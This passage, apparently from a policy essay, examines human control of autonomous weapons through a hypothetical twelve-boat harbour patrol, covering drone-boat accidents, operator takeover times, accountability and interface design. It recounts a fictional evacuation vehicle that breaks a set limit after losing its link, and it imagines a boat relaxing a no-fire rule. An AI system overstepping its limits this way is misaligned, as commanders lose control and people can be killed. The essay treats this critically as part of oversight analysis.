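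The towboat's captain had the best view of the drone and the most urgent reason to stop it, but no way to control it. The person who could send it commands was on the dock, out of danger. Under the 80-metre rule, the software treated the towboat as an obstacle to move away from, and pulling harder on the line could only make things worse. The rule may have been sensible in open water, but the drone couldn't comply with it at the end of a short tow line.

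Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. Both changes would have helped before the drone moved. But as Manson describes it, the button is a lock rather than an emergency stop, so a captain would still need a way to stop a towed drone that had started moving by itself.

Manson reports that Replicator's leaders were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. But the Navy later used armed GARCs running Lattice as one-way attack craft against the retired warship USS Peleliu at RIMPAC 2026, a naval exercise in the Pacific, according to Sandboxx.

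### Not knowing which mode it is in

The new display addresses mode confusion, in which someone operates a machine as if it were in a different mode. In 1992, for example, an Airbus descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that took their entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent.

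Confusion about who has the controls can be just as dangerous. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain tried to transfer throttle control from one bridge console to another and accidentally transferred the steering too. The sailor at the helm believed the steering had failed. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. A US Coast Guard safety alert published by Marine Link refers designers to guidance on rigorous testing of control systems to prevent "control transfer failures".

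The GARC, an unmanned boat, can run autonomously or under remote control, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Suppose the harbour operator steers boat 7 by hand for a minute and then turns to an urgent message from boat 2. If boat 7 stays in manual mode, nobody is steering it. If its software takes over again after ten seconds without a command, the boat may resume the pursuit the operator interrupted. Either rule can be reasonable, but an operator who expects one and gets the other loses control of the boat even if no equipment fails.

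### When stopping is the hazard

Engineers often design machines to stop when their software can't interpret its instructions. Two other Navy tests in 2025 showed the drawbacks of this approach.

In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed boats to shore overnight, until nine the next morning. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software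 settings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril replied that large trials combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find such faults. It said it had fixed this one before testing resumed, as Martin Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests. This is a fair defence of testing, and a boat that idles is usually better than one that speeds off. But Anduril's reply doesn't address the sailors' complaint about the advice they had received. Idling may suit a single malfunctioning boat in open water, but a dozen boats idling at night are a collision hazard.

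In July, a boat built by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit its starboard side at high speed, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water on the other side. In video obtained by Reuters, the BlackSea boat then appears to continue on its course. Reuters reports that software failures and human error contributed to both this collision and the June accident. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

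A stop is complete only when everyone nearby can steer clear of the stopped boat. If the operator halts boat 7 in the middle of a twelve-boat patrol, the software on the other eleven has to receive its position and plan courses around it, because boat 7 will no longer move out of the way.

### Taking the wheel after an hour of watching

In civil shipping, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, wants every autonomous ship now in use to have a human who is in control or "can take control if needed", according to *Coast Guard* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Most of the evidence on how fast people can take over after a long spell of monitoring comes from drivers in simulators.

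In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds. An average is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular operator will need.

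Hurrying people can make them perform worse. Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse.

Drivers who take the wheel back from automation also don't regain full control immediately. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. After about the first ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the switch came at predictable, regular intervals than if it came when they had been looking away. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had found a similar problem with decisions. When a program that helped people choose driving routes failed, those who had left the choice entirely to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves.

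At full speed, boat 7 travels about 40 metres in 2.7 seconds and 600 metres in 40 seconds. The harbour operator may well need longer than a driver, who sits in one car and can see the road and feel the car move. The operator, who is ashore, first has to find the right boat among twelve, open its camera picture, and work out which way it is heading. But a harbour approach usually has more room than a motorway, and the operator can often order the boat to idle before taking the controls.

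Boat 7 can't safely stop while it is crossing in front of a ferry, and the operator may need half a minute to start steering it well. By then, the ferry will have passed or hit it. Unless the software is causing the danger, the operator will probably do better to let the software finish the crossing. Manual control suits slower problems, such as easing a damaged boat into its berth.

Even then, the operator has eleven other boats to supervise. If each needs attention eight times an hour, about three requests will arrive while the operator steers boat 7 for two minutes.

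## What the commander decides and answers for

The commander decides what the patrol is for, how many boats one person supervises, and what the boats may do before anyone answers their requests. These decisions can leave an operator steering one boat by hand while three requests wait. If the patrol goes wrong, the commander will have to explain them.

Armies have long used mission command to direct people they can't watch. A superior states the purpose and limits of an operation, and a subordinate chooses the means. Suppose a colonel orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so that the engineers behind it can get away. If the enemy starts crossing at a ford upstream, holding the bridge no longer protects the engineers. A lieutenant who knows the purpose can move to the ford without asking, while one who knows only the order may stay at the bridge.

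Mission command goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command. It depends on a statement called the commander's intent, which sets out an operation's purpose, method and end state in a few sentences. It also depends on subordinates who understand the problem, act on their own initiative within set limits, and deserve their superior's trust.

### A casualty and a fallen tree

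*Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this method to machines. Its model would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which a machine works by itself within a commander's intent.

Hepworth and colleagues start from a conflict between control and autonomy. They think it makes little sense to build a machine that can act alone and then make it wait for a person. Constant supervision also needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that armed forces want from the machine. They deny that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability, because armed forces already assign responsibility through command and a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment.

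Hepworth and colleagues argue partly against the strictest version of the older standard, meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight with the power to intervene. But the UN experts' December 2025 draft already relied mostly on limits set in advance. What is new is how much freedom Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine within those limits. Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command", would bind a machine to the actions in its advance control directive, whereas they would sometimes let it go beyond an instruction to serve the purpose behind it.

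In one fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded and enemy missiles keep rescue aircraft away. The commander tells an unmanned ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to take the soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track, and a well-hidden but slow and difficult path. The commander picks the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

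On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the news arrives partway through.

A good driver would probably have done the same. But the vehicle broke a limit because it had lost its link and gave priority to its purpose, and on the harbour patrol the same reasoning could kill people. If Boat 7 lost its link, it might give priority to keeping attackers out and relax the order that no gun may fire without a person's approval. A lieutenant usually knows which orders can be relaxed, but a commander of boats would have to list them.

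### What a boat can share with a lieutenant

In a 2020 paper published by AUSA, the Association of the US Army, the security scholar Robert Bunker had already asked which principles of mission command apply to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revise his answers in the light of their story:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
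| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six answers improved, but a story can't show that a machine meets any of these conditions, because the story's writers decide what the machine understands. The table is better read as a specification for a vehicle that somebody would still have to build and test.

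Shared understanding is the hardest to test. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured it only from the human side, mostly by asking people how well they understand the machine. Nobody has agreed on what it would mean for the machine to understand the commander, or how to measure it.

The lack of mutual trust between a commander and an autonomous boat matters less than it seems. Lieutenants won't risk using their initiative unless they believe the colonel will stand by them after an honest mistake, but a boat doesn't need that reassurance. The commander does need grounds for relying on the boat, and these come from its record in conditions like those it now faces. Soldiers may rely on a machine for other reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a quirk in its training. The platoon could easily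 mistake this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like a military dog.

I would question the "yes" for risk acceptance, which both assessments share.

A machine can calculate the chance of a breakdown, but it has no stake in the outcome. In the story, the commander decided how much danger the wounded soldier would face.

The comparison between an autonomous boat and a lieutenant is weakest on accountability. Bunker writes that machines don't "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", and court-martialing a boat would serve no purpose. Hepworth and colleagues answer that the human commander stays accountable, along with the unit as a whole. That establishes whom to question after a shooting, but when no superior is watching, the prospect of answering for it also restrains a lieutenant who is deciding whether to fire. With a boat, testing and tighter limits have to provide that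 restraint, so a commander has good reason to give the boat less freedom than a lieutenant.

### Commanders never had complete control

Commanders don't fully control crewed operations, so critics of unmanned weapons can also expect too much control over those weapons. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe commanders' present control over operations as "acceptable, albeit not absolute". The enemy, the weather and civilians affect the result. In the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, poor communication between Marine units and their air support led to an American A-10 attacking Marines.

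Armies reduce such misunderstandings by making subordinates explain their orders. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they describe how they plan to carry out the mission, including routes, timings and risks, and the commander can correct them.

The vehicle in the evacuation story also gives a back briefing, repeating its route and main constraints. A lieutenant who can explain a plan in their own words has probably understood it, but the vehicle's briefing is weaker evidence because software can repeat or paraphrase an order and still act on something else. The commander would learn more by asking what boat 7 will do if a skipper doesn't answer a hail, then checking the answer in a simulation.

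Twelve boats running the same software also fail differently from twelve lieutenants. Suppose each lieutenant has an independent 5% chance of misreading an order, and the boats' software has the same 5% chance. The expected number of misreadings is 0.6 in both cases. There is a 46% chance that at least one lieutenant misreads the order, but the other eleven will usually have it right and may notice the mistake. The boats have only a 5% chance of any misreading, but if one happens, all twelve make it together. So imperfect control over people doesn't by itself justify accepting the same degree of control over machines.

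### Who set the veto to 20 seconds?

The commander is only one of the people whose decisions shape what a boat does. Trabucco's three-part series in the journal International Law Studies covers those decisions through design, deployment and use. She summarises it in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security.

Designers choose the training data, the learning method and how the interface presents information. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what, and they oversee training, maintenance and software updates. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and end an engagement that is going wrong. Trabucco thinks operators may have the least control of the three, even though people treat them as the main safeguard in public debate.

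Designers may influence an operator's decision by how they word a number. In Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to "95 percent enemy" than to a display that stresses the 5 percent chance of error. The facts and the operator's authority are the same in both cases.

The harbour patrol shows how such choices combine. When three contacts appear at once and the operator has 20 seconds to veto, boats leave for the second and third while the operator is still judging the second picture. Suppose boat 9, heading for the third contact, crosses water where a rowing club trains, its software fails to detect a low hull, and the collision kills a rower.

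| Setting | Who chose it | What the commander knew |
|---|---|---|
| Veto time of 20 seconds | The supplier's engineer, for trials with four boats | That the operator could veto a dispatch, but not how quickly |
| Nearest boat goes by default | A programmer who ranked boats by arrival time | Nothing |
| Boundary of the patrol area | A staff officer, using last year's chart | Where the boundary ran, but not that the rowing club had moved inside it |

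Each choice was reasonable at the time. The engineer's 20-second veto time may have worked well with four boats, and sending the nearest boat is sensible in open water. The navy's mistake was to go from four boats to twelve without reconsidering the veto time, which may not have been anyone's job.

Trabucco says commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet, but they must understand a weapon's risks. By that test, the commander could be excused for not knowing the ranking formula, but not for missing that the veto time was too short. The operator needs 15 seconds for each picture, so 20 seconds is not enough for three. Asking at the planning meeting how long each picture takes would have exposed the problem.

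Writers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Trabucco uses it to find more places where people can exercise judgment, but she avoids claiming that these separate judgments add up to meaningful control. They did not add up to it on the patrol, because nobody considered the veto time, the viewing time and the number of boats together.

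### What the law asks of a commander

"Command responsibility" has a broad meaning in the armed forces and a narrow one in criminal law. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns that writers on military AI use the term in ways that depart from its legal meaning.

Responsibility in the broad sense is close to absolute. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) cites US Navy regulations under which a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep. If the crew negligently causes a collision, the Navy can remove the captain for failing to build a crew that acts responsibly without supervision. Under that tradition, the harbour commander answers for the rower's death, regardless of who chose the 20 seconds.

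*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) examines the main elements of command responsibility in criminal law: a superior and a subordinate, a superior who knew or should have known, a failure to prevent or punish, and a causal link. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, the commander's forces must also have committed a crime. The commander's distance from the troops can also matter. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly weighed the difficulty of investigating troops in another country.

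Boat 9 can't commit a crime because it has no intentions, and the operator didn't commit one either, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for under the doctrine. The doctrine would apply if the operator had deliberately run down the rowers and the commander had ignored earlier warnings about that operator. *Command Responsibility* proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control, and it suits that purpose because it requires knowledge and the power to prevent harm. It is much less useful for convicting somebody after an accident with a machine.

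Prosecutors can also charge commanders for their own acts, a direct responsibility that Heller (2023) treats separately from command responsibility. A commander who sends boats out knowing that they will hit civilians is in the same legal position as one who knowingly shells civilians. But most war crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, so carelessness usually isn't enough to convict. National military law can punish neglect of duty, generally with lighter penalties.

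### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does harm that its makers and users could not have predicted. Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons made the idea central to the military debate.

Filler denies that the technology creates such a gap and blames institutional choices. He argues that an armed force that can't say who approved the veto time has failed to keep track of its own decisions, because it could have named someone. He adds that commanders shouldn't use a weapon whose effects they can't reasonably foresee. GIGA, a German research institute, is less confident, noting that the law holds the commander who authorises deployment accountable, but that holding one commander accountable can't account for the responsibility spread across everyone involved.

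Both are partly right. A navy can always name a person to answer for boat 9, but if everyone took reasonable care, that person may not deserve punishment.

That problem is older than autonomous weapons. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. People made every important decision, and the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban target. The US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Autonomy makes such cases harder because investigators may find no person who made the mistake. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that human and machine errors are becoming difficult to separate; failing to veto boat 9, for example, could count as either.

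### Blame for the nearest person

Investigators often blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" if they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

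The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which the crew lost track of which console controlled the steering, is a partial example. The captain and the chief petty officer in charge of training on the steering system pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also removed the admiral in charge of the fleet, who was not aboard. American safety investigators later put the main blame on the Navy's poor oversight. They also found that the design of the controls had made errors more likely, but nobody faced a court for the design.

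Filler describes a matching temptation for leaders, the "moral car wash", in which they can point to confidence scores and approved procedures and feel that the system authorised the violence. They can also plead that they knew too little about the software, which pushes the blame back down to the operator. Not asking about the veto time therefore gives a commander an excuse, unless the law or the service treats the failure to ask as a fault. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding agreement, gives some support to treating it as one. According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, it calls on commanders to "exercise appropriate care" in deploying such systems.

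### "My decision and my responsibility"

Taking the blame means something different when the person made the decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire.

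They attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

He concludes that machines should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but shouldn't make them. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, he writes, where there is little to confuse them. But a child crouching in a street could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers have to infer which from context, whereas software compares the picture with patterns it has learned. A busy harbour mouth, with its fishermen and rowers, is more like a street than the open ocean.

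The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since a skilled officer with good information got it wrong. Ramos himself says that software able to combine sensor reports and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. But the officer had enough knowledge and authority for the responsibility to be truly his. The harbour operator could not truthfully claim the same responsibility for boat 9.

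A commander also answers for refusing a machine's help. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a predictable human process over a more precise but less proven AI system may be accepting avoidable harm to feel innocent. Filler also prefers a simple, predictable system to an advanced one that nobody understands. A commander may therefore have to choose between a system that makes fewer mistakes on average and one whose mistakes are easier to foresee.

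### What the log proves

After the collision, investigators would start with the records. The entry for boat 9 might read "Dispatched at 20 s. Not vetoed", followed by the operator's name. The entry would be accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the operator had considered the proposal and chosen not to veto it.

Filler separates traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, from accountability, under which a person must answer for it. A detailed log can provide evidence for holding someone to account, and software often leaves a better record than a tired officer's memory. But each entry supports only a limited conclusion:

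| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval under the operator's name | Someone using that account clicked, and when | Whether it was the operator, and what they understood |
| No veto | The time ran out | Whether the operator saw the proposal |
| Picture open for 2 seconds | A careful check was impossible | Why the operator hurried |
| Picture open for 40 seconds | There was time for a check | Whether the operator was looking at it |
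| Commander's signature on the plan | The commander accepted the plan | Whether anyone explained the settings |

Investigators can use a log more reliably to show that an operator didn't understand a proposal than to show that the operator did. If the log shows that nobody opened the third picture, the operator can't have judged it. This helps the operator's defence if investigators also see that the first two pictures took up all 20 seconds. They need the timing of all three proposals to see this, and the entry about boat 9 alone would mislead them.

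A log that starts with the patrol also leaves out the most important decisions. The engineer chose the veto time months earlier, and the staff officer drew the boundary from an old chart. Unless the navy records who chose each setting, who approved the move to twelve boats and what they told the commander, the operator will be the only person named in the record of the collision.

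## Design choices that preserve control

The navy could have changed the 20-second veto before boat 9 met a rowing crew if it had asked how long an operator needs to judge a picture. Armed forces make many such choices when they buy and configure a command interface. There is plenty of published guidance, but operators have tested little of it.

### Where the advice comes from

One of the fuller design methods comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) want people to make every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. They consider three ways an armed force could achieve this: banning machines from certain settings, improving how people and machines work together, and building machines that reason about morality. They think the technology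 for the third is still at an early stage.

Most of the proposals by van Diggelen and colleagues concern teamwork. For example, a surveillance drone might invade civilians' privacy by flying low over them. An operator can watch the flight and send the drone higher when people appear, or set a rule before launch that it must never fly low over people. They prefer to settle as much as possible before the mission and leave room for corrections during it.

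In a trial of an early design, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, accompanied by an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Some said human control was important, but not if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was friendly. So they wanted fewer requests and more information, which are hard to provide on the same screen. The trial recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had, for example if the robot never received their last order.

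The other guidance relies more on expert opinion. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws on interviews with eight experts and lessons from automated cars. Puscas concludes that an interface gives people control only if they can achieve their goals with it and are trained to use it. People also fall back on the interface when events go beyond the limits they set in advance. Displays that explain an AI system's reasoning can help, but they make the interface more complicated, which can weaken control.

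NATO's research organisation released a report on meaningful human control in military AI on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that it identifies 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for whole organisations. The research group found no method that suits every system, and it wants designers to involve affected people from the start.

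*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, reproduces requirements that the same group drafted for buyers of military AI. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with something measurable, and nearly all the disagreement about control is over what to put there. The harbour navy might write "30 seconds with the picture open, while eleven other boats are running", and a tester could then fail a design that allowed only 20.

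The broadest set of recommendations is in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark. It collects the views of 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields through surveys, interviews and workshops. They want interfaces to offer several courses of action, show the data that led to a proposed target, and avoid nudging the user towards one answer. During operations, they recommend cross-checking the software's output, having several operators review a targeting decision, and slowing down when the situation allows.

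These documents give much of the same advice, but they are not fully independent. Van Diggelen belonged to the NATO group and reviewed Puscas's study, and Puscas contributed to the toolkit. Their shared advice is a good list of ideas to test.

### Making people think before they approve

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in April 2026, Holland Michel (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control. He objects that an operator can meet the usual standard by having a kill switch and never touching it. He wants the operator to be present, undistracted and thinking. He suggests cognitive forcing as one aid. For example, a weapon's interface might refuse an approval until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target.

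The idea comes from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry promoted it as a guard against hasty diagnoses. The best-known experiment with AI advice is civilian too. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard asked 199 people to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who got it immediately with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

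Making people commit to an answer first can also make them too stubborn. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step didn't lengthen the task, probably because the radiologists had to study the X-ray anyway, but it would slow down a harbour operator who would otherwise have clicked "approve" without opening the picture.

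Requiring the operator's approval before firing at the motorboat still seems the better choice. If the operator refuses a sound proposal, the patrol loses time, but if the operator accepts a bad one, people may die. When the proposal is only to send a boat to take a look, the two mistakes are about equally serious, so the extra approval step is hard to justify.

Another way to slow people down is to make them write a reason. Daniella Meeker and colleagues tried this with doctors who prescribed antibiotics for infections that antibiotics can't treat. A prompt asked for a written justification, which went into the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record showed "No justification given". Over 18 months, unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell at practices without the prompt, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the researchers attributed about seven percentage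 points of the drop to the prompt. In the year after the prompts ended, the rate rose to about 10%.

A written reason also helps investigators trace a decision to someone who understood it, unless people learn to type "as briefed" every time. Doctors similarly dismiss warnings that interrupt them too often. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, often because the alerts were irrelevant. A target board should therefore ask for a reason only when someone approves force, and should never make refusing harder than approving.

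Reminding operators to check the automation may have no effect. In 2001 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave some airline crews a display prompt to verify what the automation told them, and trained some crews about automation bias. Neither measure had a detectable effect. Two pilots were also no better than one at avoiding errors from automation bias, so requiring a second person's signature may not catch these mistakes either.

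The value of a second check depends on whether the checker looks at the evidence afresh. Suppose each officer would miss 20% of bad proposals. If they judge separately, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second officer simply copies the first seven times in ten, they jointly miss about 15%:

0.2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.152

The interface can keep two officers' checks independent by hiding the first officer's answer until the second has answered. Holland Michel's "other sources" must also be independent. A radar track is not an independent check on a camera picture if the same recognition software has processed both.

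### How many approvals an hour

Under approval by consent, silence counts as a refusal. This keeps the decision with the operator, because failing to answer while distracted by a message from boat 2 doesn't give boat 7 permission to fire. Results from the twelve-person experiment with simulated aircraft favoured consent, but the TNO soldiers' complaint shows the drawback of a machine that asks about everything. Consent is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. The screen should also state what will happen if the operator doesn't answer, in words such as "No answer: boat 7 holds fire".

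Even if an interface requires an officer's consent to each proposal, the officer could approve 180 an hour. Limiting the rate of approvals would prevent this and give the officer time to consider each proposal. US federal rules set such a limit for laboratory technicians who look for cancer cells in cervical smears. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which averages nearly five minutes a slide. The limit gives technicians this time but can't ensure that they use it.

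A headquarters could do the same with targets. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers worked 12 hours each to get through 1,000 targets. If a rule required 30 minutes for each target, they would finish 480, and the commander would have to find 22 more reviewers or leave 520 targets for another day. This is the rule's drawback, but it is also a good reason to have the rule. Without the rule, the commander could strike all 1,000 targets without noticing that anything had been lost in the review.

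The harbour patrol can't delay dealing with a motorboat, so a limit on how many requests an operator handles needs a rule for the excess. If the operator may handle no more than four requests to fire in an hour, the fifth could go to a second officer. It must not go to the software, because the navy would then have the least control during a raid, when its operators are busiest.

### Showing doubt, age and mode

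Showing a system's uncertainty can improve people's understanding if they can act on the information. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter showed this in a 2006 simulator study in which a program diagnosed ice on the aircraft for 30 flight instructors. Some instructors knew only the program's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence in each diagnosis change as they flew. Those who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

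A confidence figure can mislead. Suppose one small boat in 200 off the harbour is an attacker, and the software flags 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless boats. Out of 1,000 boats, five are attackers, and the software flags four or five of them. It also flags about 50 of the 995 harmless boats. Only about one flagged boat in twelve is therefore an attacker, even though the software is truthfully described as 90% sensitive. An operator would learn much more from "About 1 in 12 boats flagged like this is hostile" than from "90%", but the navy needs local records to calculate that figure, and it changes if an attack is expected.

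Showing the age of data is easier, because the software usually has a time stamp already, but designers have to choose the right one. In 2012, American accident investigators warned pilots that the radar data in cockpit weather pictures could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the display, which was counted from when a service had assembled the picture. The investigators linked the problem to fatal accidents.

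Boat 7's picture of the motorboat also has an age, and so does the label that software attached to it at 10 seconds. The display should count age from when the sensor made the observation. If it shows when each message arrived instead, an old label looks new every time the boat repeats it. A map can also draw a ring around a contact to show how far it may have moved. At 10 metres per second, a position 30 seconds old gets a ring with a 300-metre radius. On a busy night, twelve or more growing rings could hide the map, so the operator needs to be able to turn off the unimportant ones.

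The school in Minab is a case for showing, beside the approve button, the date when a person last confirmed what a building in the target database was. The interface would also show any newer picture that nobody has compared with the database entry.

A prominent mode display, like the one engineers added after the towboat accident in California, shows who is steering, but people may not read it. In a study published in 2007, Sarter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Some read the mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. A label such as "MANUAL: boat 7 stops if you let go" is therefore more helpful than "MANUAL" alone. It takes up more space, but it shows the operator what will happen next.

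### Permissions that run out

An approval given at 200 seconds is based on what the operator knew then. If it stays valid until somebody withdraws it, the armed boat may act on it long after the motorboat has turned away. With an expiry time, the permission ends automatically, so the gun locks even if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails. This limits how old the operator's understanding can be when the boat acts on it.

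Evidence for this principle comes from hospitals, where urinary catheters often stay in longer than patients need them because someone has to decide to remove them. In a 2014 review, Jennifer Meddings and colleagues examined studies in which staff received reminders, or in which the order for the catheter expired unless somebody renewed it. Infections fell by about half. Many of the hospitals had made other changes as well, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the reminders and expiring orders. Catheters are also very different from weapons, but in both cases a decision can stay in effect after the reasons for it no longer apply.

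Short permissions can expire at a bad moment. If permission to block a contact expires while boat 7 is crossing the contact's bow, the boat must still finish the manoeuvre safely. Short permissions also need renewing more often, and an operator who renews the same one every five minutes may soon do it without looking.

Limits on where and when a machine can operate also help preserve control, because they keep it in conditions where people's earlier judgment is likely to hold. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use this mode in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. The researchers also suggest allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in towns, and add that some machines may be too unpredictable to use anywhere.

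Such limits can greatly reduce how many harmless boats a rule affects. As a rough example, suppose four harmless boats an hour enter a stretch of water by day, and one every five hours at night. If a rule lets the patrol block unknown boats there around the clock, the patrol will meet about 50 harmless boats a day. If the rule applies for only two hours at night, the patrol will meet about one every two and a half days while it is in force. But the fishing boat in the storm also came at night, so a small expected number doesn't justify a rule that lets the patrol kill whoever turns up.

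Boardman and McNeish recommend such limits, as does the AutoPractices Project. Military practice and reasoning about exposure support them. One weakness is that an enemy who learns where the boundaries are can wait just outside them.

### A stop that does not ask

A stop channel separate from the connection that carries orders helps operators keep the power to stop a unit. Factories have long used this principle. The international standard for emergency stops requires the stop function to work at all times and to override every other function. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide to start it again.

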